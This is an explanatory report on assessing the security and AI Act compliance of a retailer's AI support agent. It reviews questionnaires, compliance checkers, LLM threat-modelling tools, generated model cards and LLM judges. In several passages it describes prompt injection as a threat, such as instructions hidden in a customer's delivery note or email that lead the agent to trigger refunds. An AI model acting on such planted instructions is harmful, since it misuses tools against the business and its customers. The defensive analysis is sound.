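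| | B passes it | B fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes it | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| A fails it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 40 of the 50 controls, or 80%. But they would often agree by chance, because both of them pass most controls. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this.

1. Each reviewer passes 80% of the controls. If they did so at random, both would pass the same control 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time.
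2. Each fails 20%, so both would fail the same control 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.
3. Agreement expected by chance is therefore 64% + 4% = 68%.
4. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most there could have been: (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 ÷ 0.32 = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance alone would produce agreement on 34 controls. The reviewers agreed on six more, out of a possible 16.

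Each reviewer marked ten controls as failed, but they agreed on only five. If the retailer had hired only one reviewer, half of its list of fixes would have depended on which one it hired.

Kappa depends on how common failures are. If the reviewers had both passed 20 controls, both failed 20 and split on the other ten, five each way, they would still have agreed on 80%, but kappa would have been 0.6 rather than 0.375. Kappa is also imprecise with so few controls. A rough 95% range for the 0.375 runs from 0.03 to 0.72, so the retailer can't tell from this one trial whether the agreement is poor or fairly good. It should publish the whole table along with kappa.

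The direction of the disagreements helps to explain them. Here each reviewer passed five of the ten disputed controls, which suggests that the questions are ambiguous or that the reviewers looked at different evidence. If A had passed all ten and B had failed them, kappa would have been slightly higher, at 0.41, but B would clearly be applying a stricter standard. The retailer could fix that by defining a pass more precisely.

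The reviewers should record their answers before discussing them. Discussion is a good way to settle the ten disputed controls, but agreement reached that way doesn't show how clear the questions were. Tao and colleagues, for instance, had two people classify the features of the compliance tools separately and then resolve their differences. They reported only the final answers and didn't calculate an agreement statistic, because the task was small, so readers can't tell how much those classifications depended on judgement.

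After rewriting the unclear questions, the retailer should test them on different controls, because the reviewers will remember their first answers. Even if the reviewers mostly agree, their answers could be wrong. For example, both might pass the refund limit because they read the same out-of-date design document.

### The AI-CAIQ, a published questionnaire

The retailer doesn't have to write every question itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), released in June, is a standard form for organisations that build or use AI to assess their own controls. It lists each control with one or more questions, and classifies the control by type of asset and by stage in the system's life. It also has a section for respondents to justify each answer and provide evidence.

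The form has 320 questions covering 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). Because there are more questions than controls, a control with several parts can be split into separate questions. One domain, Model Security, has 13 controls for threats such as poisoning, theft of a model's weights and prompt injection. Bregkou also mentions a specific control for prompt injection, AIS-15, under application security, so a reviewer interested in that threat should check both domains.

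She recommends identifying the AI systems, selecting the controls that apply, putting them in place, and then using the questionnaire to check them. Which controls apply depends partly on the organisation's role. The accompanying guidance distinguishes model providers, application providers, companies that combine services from others, cloud providers and AI customers. The retailer is both an application provider, because it built the support agent, and a customer of the model provider. It can answer questions about its refund tool, but only the model provider can answer those about protecting the model's weights.

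One sample question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" "Annually" is better than "periodically" because two people can check the date of the last review. But a manager could sign the same policy every year without reading it, so the evidence section is essential. The retailer should ask for the latest review and the changes that resulted from it. The AI-CAIQ extends an older questionnaire for cloud services, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4* (2024) describes as a set of yes/no questions. A buyer who receives only "yes" answers should ask for the rest of the completed questionnaire.

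Companies can publish their completed forms in a public registry, where the retailer may find its provider's answers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains that a Level 1 listing is a self-assessment, while Level 2 requires an independent assessment. The Alliance also offers automated scoring, according to its *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, but a Level 1 badge for passing it doesn't mean an auditor has inspected the system.

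In *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (October 2025), the Cloud Security Alliance told companies to submit version 1.0.2 of the questionnaire, so an older listing may not cover the current questions.

A completed AI-CAIQ doesn't show that a company complies with the AI Act. Bregkou reports that the Act fully covers only 50 of the Alliance's 247 control objectives and doesn't cover 85 at all, largely because it doesn't prescribe ordinary infrastructure security. A company preparing for a regulator would need to know how many of the Act's duties the questionnaire covers, which this comparison doesn't measure.

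### How well compliance checkers work

Tao and colleagues collected 45 online tools for checking compliance with the Act and inspected them in September 2025. They then chose 12 that were public, popular, based on the final text of the law and able to assess a system. Six were branching questionnaires, two were fixed questionnaires, two were chatbots and two analysed technical material such as model documentation. Ten of the 12 didn't use AI. One of the tools had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, so mistakes in its questions could affect many companies.

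The checkers were much better at covering the Act's risk categories than the work that follows from them.

| Part of the AI Act | Checkers that covered it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | 10 |
| Classification as high-risk | 10 |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI | 9 |
| Risk management, data governance, documentation, logs and human oversight | 4 or 5 for each |
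| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | 3 |

None of the eight questionnaires covered the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Tao and colleagues suggest that a few questions are enough to classify a system, but that checking its security requires evidence about how the company built and tested it. A tool offered only for classification doesn't need to go further, but a company might mistake the result for a full review.

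The researchers ran six invented cases through each of the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. The cases were software that reads employees' emotions, a tool that ranks job applicants, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. All eight questionnaires gave a risk level and some duties, but only four identified the user's role under the Act. That omission could mislead the retailer, because a company that builds its own support agent has different duties from one that uses somebody else's.

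Many of the reports were also vague. On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained wording that signalled doubt or a condition. The rate was 34% for the most definite tool and 92% for the least definite, whose reports averaged only about three sentences. Reports on the spam filter, which official guidance treats as minimal or no risk, were more hedged than those on the tool for ranking applicants.

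Some hedging is justified, since the law contains conditions and a checker can't know everything about a system. Tao and colleagues' count can't separate justified hedging from evasive wording. They recommend that a report include its current conclusion, the missing fact and how that fact would change the answer. For the support agent, this might read: "The system isn't high-risk, but it will be if it begins deciding which customers can pay in instalments."

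The reports were even weaker on what to do next. The researchers found 220 sentences containing words such as "must", "should" or "need", and 168 of them (76%) gave no practical instruction. Most of these stated a duty without explaining how to fulfil it. If such statements count as useful advice, the share of unhelpful sentences falls to 15%. A lawyer might be satisfied with the duty alone, but a small company without a lawyer would still not know who had to do what.

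None of the 12 tools had an explicit check for incomplete or contradictory answers. One fixed questionnaire included a yes/no question with a double negative, which makes it easy to give the opposite of the intended answer. Two tools gave compliance scores but did not always make clear where the scores came from. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5, so a saved report should name the model that produced it.

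The study can't show how often the checkers were wrong, because the researchers didn't establish a definitive legal answer for every case. They also filled in the forms themselves from prepared descriptions. A shop owner who had never heard of "biometric categorisation" would probably make more mistakes.

A checker could still help the retailer before it adds the instalment feature, if the retailer treats the checker's report as a list of questions for a lawyer. The retailer should also confirm that the checker gives the current dates, because the researchers inspected these checkers before the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

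## Threat lists written by language models

Most of those compliance checkers follow fixed rules, and so did the first software for listing threats. In OWASP Threat Dragon, for example, the user draws a data flow diagram, and the software adds stock STRIDE threats for each type of element and each flow across a trust boundary (*ThreatForest*, 2026). Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool works similarly.

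Given the retailer's diagram, such a tool would suggest the same threats for flow 3 as for any other flow out of a database. It can't take into account that an order record includes a delivery note that the customer typed. A language model can read a sentence about the delivery note and suggest that someone might hide an instruction in the note. It can also list threats to a feature that the system doesn't have.

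### From a description to a list

STRIDE GPT, an open-source tool by Matthew Adams, produces a list in five steps.

1. The user describes the application, including how people log in, whether it faces the internet and whether it handles sensitive data.
2. The user adds a diagram, or asks the model to draft one and then corrects it.
3. The software combines the description, the diagram and the relevant catalogues into a prompt. For an agent, the catalogues include OWASP's separate lists for language-model applications and for agents.
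4. The model writes threats under the STRIDE headings. It can also suggest fixes, write test cases and assign scores under DREAD, the method Shostack criticised.
5. The software puts the answer into a standard format and drops any catalogue reference that isn't a proper identifier.

The last step catches malformed references but not made-up threats, so the quality of the list depends heavily on the first two steps. If the user draws the diagram in the tool's own editor, the software reads the components, connections and trust boundaries directly from the file, which gives the model more information than a picture would.

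*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) describes a more elaborate design, in which the tool stores requirements, design documents and old threat models, retrieves those most similar to the request and adds them to the prompt. If it retrieves too much, important details may get lost or cut off. The paper also cites evidence that models prefer text written by other models, so if the store fills with machine-written threat models, they could crowd out those written by experts.

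Retrieval may not help much. In *GARAGE* (2026), models generated possible attacks on cars, and switching retrieval off made a negligible difference.

After the model answers, ThreMoLIA checks the format, tests whether the list follows rules about how answers should relate to one another, and summarises the results in a "health score". Much of this was still a plan in 2025. For the retailer, a sensible rule would be that renaming the order database must not change the threats to it. A good health score would show that the list is consistent, but the list could still miss the refund tool.

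### Tests against flaws and experts

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, compared ThreMoLIA with Microsoft's rule-based tool on two deliberately vulnerable applications. The test used seven known vulnerabilities in AzureGoat, a cloud application, and 63 in VulnBank, a mock bank. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions of the applications but not the list of vulnerabilities. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat from the tool described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

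| Application and input | ThreMoLIA with GPT-5 | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank, basic input | 46 of 63 | 35 of 63 |
| VulnBank, with some project documentation | 54 of 63 | |
| VulnBank, with more documentation | 52 of 63 | |
| VulnBank, last two lists merged | 58 of 63 | |

ThreMoLIA's headline result, 65 of 70 vulnerabilities (93%) against 39, uses the merged list. Its total is 61 with the best unmerged result for VulnBank, and 53 with only the basic input. Each configuration also combines three runs. ThreMoLIA is still well ahead, and merging lists is reasonable in practice, but a single run would probably find less than 93% of the vulnerabilities.

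Ten of VulnBank's vulnerabilities were in its AI customer support, the part most like the retailer's system. Microsoft's tool missed all ten, and the best ThreMoLIA configurations covered them all. For the retailer, this is the strongest argument in the study for using a language model instead of fixed rules.

Adamov and colleagues, who built ThreMoLIA, did not count false alarms. The tool uses a language model to remove invented threats from its list, and the researchers treat every remaining threat as valid, even if it matches no known vulnerability. They have some reason to, because a threat can be real even if the software already blocks it. But the retailer would have to pay someone to read the list, and the coverage figures don't show whether it would have 70 entries or 700. The researchers plan to report precision in a later paper.

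Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) report much less favourable results in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*. They collected 56 threat models that six tools had produced for two systems using biometric authentication, and used software that compares the meaning of sentences to match them against four baselines representing human novices and experts. The machine-written threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly, especially on expert-level threats. A company would most want a tool to find these, since its own staff can probably find the easy ones.

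The prompt affected the results about as much as the model's reasoning ability did, so a buyer should ask how a tool builds its prompt as well as which model it uses.

*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (Zelenskiy and Sadovykh, 2025) tested three models on 24 system descriptions whose reference lists contained 745 known threats, using both a single agent and two agents working together. The models sped up the work and suggested some plausible threats missing from the reference lists, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' threat models.

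STRIDE GPT did poorly in a small, unpublished test at Carnegie Mellon University in summer 2025, which its author describes in *Threat Modeling with LLMs*. All the methods tested used Gemini 2.5 Pro to review a sample application that writes newsletters.

| Method | Precision | Recall, general threats | Recall, machine-learning threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE GPT | 14% | 43% | 20% |
| Interview with the developer, plus context the developer had checked | 75% | 43% | 60% |
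| The same, plus a search for threats spanning several components | 46% | 86% | 100% |

The author attributes STRIDE GPT's low scores to its assumptions about the system. The more successful method uses one model to generate questions for the developer and another to determine when there is enough information. The developer then verifies the resulting lists of attackers, entry points, assets and assumptions.

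These percentages are consistent with a reference list of only seven general threats and five machine-learning threats, so finding one more threat would raise recall by 14 or 20 percentage points, respectively. For comparison, Scandariato's first student teams averaged 81% precision and 36% recall on a different system. STRIDE GPT's recall was similar, but about six of every seven threats it listed were false alarms. The tool has changed a lot since it was tested.

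### Tests of labelling

Some high scores measure a narrower skill. In *ACSE-Eval*, Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025) built 100 designs for Amazon's cloud, with threat models written by security engineers. They gave six language models the code that sets up each design. Some runs also included a diagram written as code and three worked examples, and the scores below come from the runs with both. These scores measure recall separately for STRIDE, for OWASP's ten application risks and for ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

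| Model | STRIDE | OWASP | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 75% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 85% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 72% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 62% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20% | 15% | 8% |

I don't think GPT-4.1's 99% means that it found nearly every threat. STRIDE has six categories, OWASP's list has ten and ATT&CK has hundreds of techniques, and scores fall as the number of labels rises. A model that put all six STRIDE headings on every design could probably score close to 100%, because recall doesn't penalize false alarms. The ATT&CK column is probably a better guide to how precisely the models understood the attacks.

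The same prompt also raised some models' scores and lowered others'. With the diagram supplied, adding three examples raised GPT-4o's STRIDE score from 66% to 84% but cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 58% to 20%. Supplying the diagram without examples raised GPT-4.1's OWASP score from 82% to 88%, while DeepSeek's fell slightly. Shostack + Friends' *Appsec Roundup* (2025) warns that even very small wording changes can have large effects on such systems. If the retailer switches to another model, it can't assume its old prompt will work equally well.

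*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well eight small open models could classify threats, not whether they could find them. The researchers gave the models descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied. They tried 52 configurations, varying the model, the prompt and the randomness of the output. Models with extra training on security or telecoms texts did not consistently beat general ones. Larger models usually did better, but not well enough to rely on. Some answers were empty, looked like computer code or contained categories that STRIDE doesn't have.

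An earlier test by AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), used larger commercial models. The best average accuracy was 72%, according to Carleton University's summary. Each model made only 36 yes-or-no decisions per prompt, one for each pairing of six threats with six categories, and a correct "no" counted as much as a correct "yes".

These labelling errors would do the retailer little harm, since it can still fix a well-described threat that is under the wrong heading. The finding that small models often fail to follow the required format is more relevant. A retailer might choose a small model to keep its design documents off outside servers, and it would then have to check the output for missing or meaningless entries.

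### Why the results conflict

A tool's score depends on what counts as a match. In *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026), a model listed 12 threats for a system whose reference list contained 11. Its list covered five of the 11 fully and six partly. The score is 45% if only full matches count, 73% if partial matches count as half, and 100% if they count as full matches.

For the retailer, "a customer misuses the refund tool" would be a partial match for "a customer sends many emails requesting refunds of 90 euros each". An engineer who read only the first version might check the limit on a single refund and consider the problem solved.

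The reference list matters just as much. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used the output of Microsoft's tool as the correct list of threats for 50 banking systems. The tool would score 100% by definition, and any real threat a model found that was missing from the tool's library would count as a false alarm. Adamov and colleagues found that the same tool covered only 56% of the known vulnerabilities in their applications. So a model that copied the tool's mistakes could do well in the first study but miss many of the known vulnerabilities in the second.

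Lists also differ in how specific their threats are. *GARAGE* found that models were good at inferring general tactics but poor at anything requiring details of how a system works. Coverage was only 15% for the stage in which an attacker runs malicious code. This weakness may partly explain why tools did so badly on the expert-level threats in the biometric systems, if experts know more of those details.

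The models in these tests are also old by the standards of late 2026.

| Test | Models | Newest model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Munshi and colleagues | Six, listed above | First half of 2025 |
| Zelenskiy and Sadovykh | OpenAI's o1 and o3, Anthropic's Sonnet | 2025 |
| *Threat Modeling with LLMs* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | First half of 2025 |
| AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-2, Sonar, Gemini 2.5 Pro | First half of 2025 |
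| Pourhanifeh and colleagues | Eight small open models | 2025 |
| Adamov and colleagues | GPT-5 | August 2025 |

Mollaeefar and colleagues published in 2025, so the models they used date from that year or earlier. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 by March 2026, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. Current models would probably find more threats and invent fewer details, so the low scores from 2025 are poor evidence of what a tool can do today. But a newer model still has no information about a delivery note that nobody mentioned, so some errors caused by thin descriptions will remain.

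### Agents that read the code

An agent can fill in some of those missing facts by reading the software. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells one that builds threat models from source code and design documents. STRIDE GPT now has a similar mode. It divides the code into subsystems, sends an agent to read and search the files of each, then looks for threats that cross several subsystems.

The release notes for version 0.20 describe a serious failure in the earlier planning step. The planner received an alphabetical sample of files, so one folder early in the alphabet could fill the whole sample. On crAPI, an OWASP test application, the plan left out two of the six services, and the tool still reported the run as complete. At the retailer, the same fault could have caused the plan to leave out the tool runner.

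The new version samples files from every folder and records whether the analysis of each subsystem finished, failed or never started. It also checks that all code the agent quotes appears in the actual file. A reviewer still has to decide whether that code creates a threat.

The new version also stops the agent from reading version-control folders, which can contain access keys. A threat-modelling agent connected to real code is another AI system with access to sensitive data, so it needs its own row in the data inventory.

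The researcher who ran the Carnegie Mellon test suspects that a coding agent could now match or beat the interview method, because it can get the answers from the code. Published tests haven't settled this yet. The closest evidence comes from searches for vulnerabilities, which are easier to score than threats.

*Antaeus* (2026) covers 35 logic flaws, in which the code runs as written but enforces the wrong rule. An example would be a refund limit that applies to each payment instead of to the whole order. The Antaeus method gives a model context from the whole code repository and works through every function under consideration. It found 20 of the flaws with Claude Opus 4.7 and also 20 with the newer Opus 4.8. With GPT-5.4 it found 14, while the best competing method found 13.

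Agents that chose what to read inspected only some of the functions, which is partly why they raised fewer false alarms than Antaeus. An agent that reports few threats may have stopped early. Going through every function has the same advantage that STRIDE per element gives a human reviewer.

*ACaM* (November 2026) reports that standard static analysis, which traces data through code without running it, can't follow the step in an AI agent where the model's output determines which tool runs. In the support agent, this step is flow 5, from the hosted model to the tool runner. The paper also reports that treating the model as if it simply passed its input along made the analysis worse. A clean result from an ordinary code scanner is therefore weak evidence that a customer's email can't trigger a refund.

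An agent that reads the code also misses facts that aren't in it. It could discover that retrieval never checks the sender, but not that supervisors approve refund requests without reading them.

### Judging threats with a model's advice

A person checking a threat list can also ask a model whether each threat is real. Mbaka and Tuma tried this in a pilot with 41 master's students and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. Each student judged 20 threats to two common software tasks. Half the threats were real, and the researchers had invented the rest. Some students had a data flow diagram, the model's help or both. The last column below adds up the real threats the students accepted and the invented ones they rejected.

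| Help given | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Invented threats accepted, of 10 | Correct judgements, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and model | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with the model's help accepted more real threats, but also more invented ones. Among students without a diagram, the two effects almost cancelled out. Students with both a diagram and the model's help did little better than random guessing. Each group had about ten students, so this last result may be due to chance, and there is no obvious reason why a diagram would make a model's advice more harmful.

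The students' behaviour is more worrying than the averages. All 21 who used the model accepted the first advice it gave. Only two of them had hands-on security experience, so most were poorly equipped to notice a mistake. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but people who accept its first answer would still miss the ones it made.

Mbaka and Tuma don't seem to have published the results of their planned experiment with practitioners, and the later study by Mbaka and colleagues is about diagrams. The evidence on advice from models therefore still comes from students using a model that is several generations old.

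A threat list can include real threats and still be hard to use. In May 2026, Shostack + Friends' *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* criticised a threat model that Claude had written for a short piece of code. Its list of assets mixed things worth stealing, such as the user database, with methods of attack and their effects. The post calls the answer credible enough to convince a non-expert but hard to act on. This is one answer to one general prompt, and the blog's owner sells training in threat modelling, but readers can check for themselves that the list mixes these categories.

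In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti suggest that a useful threat description identifies the design flaw, proposes a fix, explains why the threat matters and fits the system under review. Precision and recall don't measure these qualities.

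## Questionnaires and model cards filled in or judged by language models

Companies also use language models to write model cards and questionnaire answers from source material, and to judge answers that somebody has already written. Mistakes in judging are more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose a tool writes that the provider tested version 3.2 against hidden instructions, when the provider tested only version 3.1. The retailer can still catch the error by opening the test report. If a model then passes the answer, probably nobody will open the report.

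### Writing a card from a model's files

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, removed the existing cards of 48 popular models on Hugging Face. For each model, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files and any research paper about the model, and asked it to write a new card. Gemini had to cite a source for every statement and write "Insufficient information" where the files did not contain an answer.

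Two language models then checked each section against the files it cited, and a third settled their disagreements. The judges found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%). The other 22 had one to three faulty sections each, about 31 in total. Roughly a third of all sections were blank, about as many as in the original cards. The judges found errors in around 3% of the rest.

Most of the errors (60%) were statements that didn't match their source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% were guesses, such as when Gemini inferred a model's language specialisation from its name. Some sources also contradicted each other. For Whisper, a speech recognition model, the generated card repeated a setting of 80 from the paper, although the configuration file for the released version gave 128.

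The 54% figure is less reliable than it looks because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the cards and was also one of the two main judges, and no person verified the verdicts. The judges also saw only the files that a card cited, so a card could omit a file that contradicted it without losing marks.

The research paper, available for 26 of the 48 models, was the most important source. When Toma and colleagues removed it and generated the cards again, 21 of the 26 cards had nothing on performance measures and 23 had nothing on the evaluation data. Gemini couldn't report tests that the remaining files didn't mention. The 48 models were unusually well documented, since the researchers had chosen only models whose original cards had at least 1,000 words of description.

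Toma and colleagues also report that the generated cards were very similar in meaning to the originals, with an average score of 0.9 out of 1. But the cards written without the paper still scored 0.91 against the versions written with it, despite the new blanks. This kind of similarity score is weak evidence for a buyer, because it hardly falls when the test results are missing.

The researchers also gave the language model the easier task of moving an existing card's contents under standard headings, and checked most of the results by hand. The typical card kept about 94% of its information, but one lost more than half. In about 10% of the sections, the language model added or misinterpreted something. The section on intended users was among the worst, with problems in 15 of the 48 cards. The language model often listed groups such as businesses and educators when the original card named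 only a few users or none. This error is serious for buyers, who may take the list as the developer's own statement that the model described in the card suits a business.

### Why a well-written card can be incomplete

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test from 2,541 sets of documents. Each set contains a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. Ten language models wrote cards from the research papers alone. Three other models rated a sample of the cards for qualities such as accuracy and usefulness, while software counted how many of the reference card's fields were filled in on each card.

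| Model | Quality of model cards, out of 5 | Fields filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.55 | 79% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.28 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.03 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.94 | 73% |

GPT-5-Mini had the second-best quality score of the ten but left out almost four-fifths of the fields. A reviewer who read a few of its completed entries would probably be impressed, so the retailer should check a generated card against a list of the fields it needs before reading the text.

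Even the best model omitted 21% of the fields. To find out why, the researchers gave it all three sources for 100 of the cards. Its quality ratings hardly changed, and they concluded that the model struggles to find details scattered across long documents. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't directly explain the omissions, because they reported quality ratings and not the number of fields filled in.

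The reference cards were also written by language models, with three small models drafting each card and a larger one combining the drafts. Two doctoral students rated a sample of the edited cards and preferred them to unedited drafts, which is some reassurance. But the top-performing model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, had also selected the passages that the drafting models worked from. It may have done well partly because it tends to select the same passages each time.

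*AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches a paper repeatedly for missing details, then fills any remaining blanks using the cards of similar models. The software is not supposed to copy facts specific to one model, such as the developer's name, but it can infer intended uses and limitations.

Adapting a model's limitations from another model's card would be a bad idea in a security review. People learn the limitations of a particular model, usually by testing it. If the provider never tested its model with hidden instructions, the retailer can see a blank on the card and ask about it. If a sentence adapted from another model's card filled that blank, the retailer would not know to ask.

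### Filling in security questionnaires

Suppliers use similar software to answer customers' security questionnaires. A typical retrieval system works in four steps.

1. The software splits the form into separate questions.
2. It searches the supplier's earlier answers, policies and audit reports for relevant passages.
3. A language model drafts each answer from those passages and cites them.
4. An employee corrects or approves the draft.

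This should save a lot of time, because customers ask many of the same questions in different words. It also makes old mistakes easy to repeat. Suppose the provider once told a bank that, under a special contract, it deletes the bank's prompts after seven days. The software could give that answer to the retailer, whose prompts the provider keeps for a month. An employee who checked only that the cited source existed would approve the answer.

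Policies can be misleading because a written rule doesn't show that anyone follows it. If the software filling in a questionnaire can search only policies, it can draft an answer about the rule but not about what staff do.

Little published evidence exists on how accurate these tools are, so the tests of model cards are the closest guide. If a tool made mistakes as often as the judges found them in Toma and colleagues' cards, about ten of the 320 answers in a completed AI-CAIQ would be wrong, though the real number could be higher or lower. The employee in step four has to find a few errors among hundreds of fluent, correct answers, and attention tends to fade long before the end.

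The retailer should prefer a tool that answers "unknown" when it finds no good source, although a supplier in a hurry may prefer one that fills in every answer. The retailer can also ask its suppliers which answers a model drafted and which person approved them.

### Answering questions about the AI Act

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) compared five assistants that specialise in regulation with three general-purpose systems on 110 questions about the EU's AI Act. Each question had up to five criteria that a correct answer had to meet. In a harder version, the question came after a long conversation, and once the assistant had answered, the user said the answer might contain hallucinations and asked it to think again.

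| System | Fully correct answers | Fully correct, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI (specialist) | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 with simple retrieval | 89% | 89% |
| Pharos Labs (specialist) | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89% | 85% |
| Antifragile AI (specialist) | 81% | 80% |
| Anonymous company (specialist) | 81% | 85% |
| Another model with built-in search | 71% | 77% |
| Anonymous university lab (specialist) | 63% | 62% |

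Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI came first and second overall, ahead of all the general systems. But the overall score also counts brevity, citations, tone and speed, and on correctness alone neither was clearly better than GPT-5.5 with a basic retrieval tool. Their main advantage was shorter answers with fewer unnecessary citations, which could be worth paying for if a lawyer has to check every citation.

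Two of the systems that did poorly on the first version improved when the user challenged them, while the best ones got slightly worse or stayed about the same. So asking a weak assistant to reconsider may help, but a changed answer isn't necessarily better.

Some of the marking was debatable. One question asked whether a system is high-risk if it only removes duplicates from information for a use listed in Annex III. The systems being tested usually answered "not necessarily" and lost the mark, because the criterion required a clear "no". Virgolin and colleagues accept that this may partly reflect the question-writer's preference. The Act treats such a system as high-risk if it profiles people, so "not necessarily" is arguably more accurate.

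The answers follow the law as of 1 May 2026, before the EU postponed the high-risk rules. An assistant that found the new dates in August could have lost marks for using them.

### Judging documents against the AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of models as judges. It measures whether they reach the same conclusions as legal experts. Companies publish almost no technical documentation, so the benchmark uses 120 excerpts that GPT-4.1 mini wrote about invented high-risk systems.

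The model first described systems for eight uses, including hiring, exam monitoring and credit scoring. It then planned how each system would comply with or break one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Finally, it wrote the excerpt as if the system's developer were trying to demonstrate compliance. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

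Six legal experts, some of them law students, scored the excerpts for probability of compliance, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Three experts read each excerpt. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works with more than two people and with graded scores. Marino and colleagues call this agreement moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one much stricter than the others and one more lenient. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. The researchers kept their scores because excluding them after seeing the results would have overstated the agreement. The experts disagreed most about risk management in a credit-scoring system, which one expert scored 1 and the other two scored 5. A retailer that asked only one of these three to assess its instalment feature could have received either score.

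Ten language models then scored the same excerpts. The table compares each model's scores with the median of the three experts' scores, using a weighted kappa in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. A positive number in the last column means the model was more lenient than the experts on average.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Average difference from the experts |
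|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.15 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.11 |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.26 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.74 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. This is a strong result, especially since the experts could look things up and the models couldn't. The 0.863 and the 0.651 don't show that Gemini agreed with the experts better than they agreed with each other, because they are different statistics and a median of three scores varies less than one person's score. A fairer comparison would test how well each expert matched the median of the others.

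The direction of a model's errors matters as much as their size. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54.2% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 1.7% lower. If the retailer used it to decide which documents a lawyer should read, most of its mistakes would keep the lawyer from seeing documents with problems. A model that scored too low would waste some of the lawyer's time, but the lawyer could correct its mistakes.

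When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient, but its scores matched the experts' less well on all three other measures. The model seems to have marked down some of the wrong excerpts.

### What the excerpts leave untested

The experts gave the excerpts a median plausibility score of 4 out of 5. But each violation began as a written plan, so an attentive reader can usually find signs of it in the text. Real documentation can describe a perfect process that nobody follows. For example, the retailer's documentation might say that staff can overrule any credit decision when the software ignores their changes. Both a model and a lawyer would pass it if they read only the documentation.

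Real documentation is also much longer. An excerpt about one article can't show whether a judge would notice a contradiction between a commitment on page 12 to keep logs for a year and a statement on page 140 that the software deletes them after a week. The models also didn't have to work out which articles applied, because the researchers supplied the right one each time. All the systems were high-risk, so the test doesn't show whether a model could tell that the support agent is not high-risk.

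Compliance professionals told Marino and colleagues that real assessments involve long discussions between lawyers, engineers and regulators. In AIReg-Bench, the models had one chance to answer and couldn't ask for a missing test report, which a human assessor would often do before giving any score.

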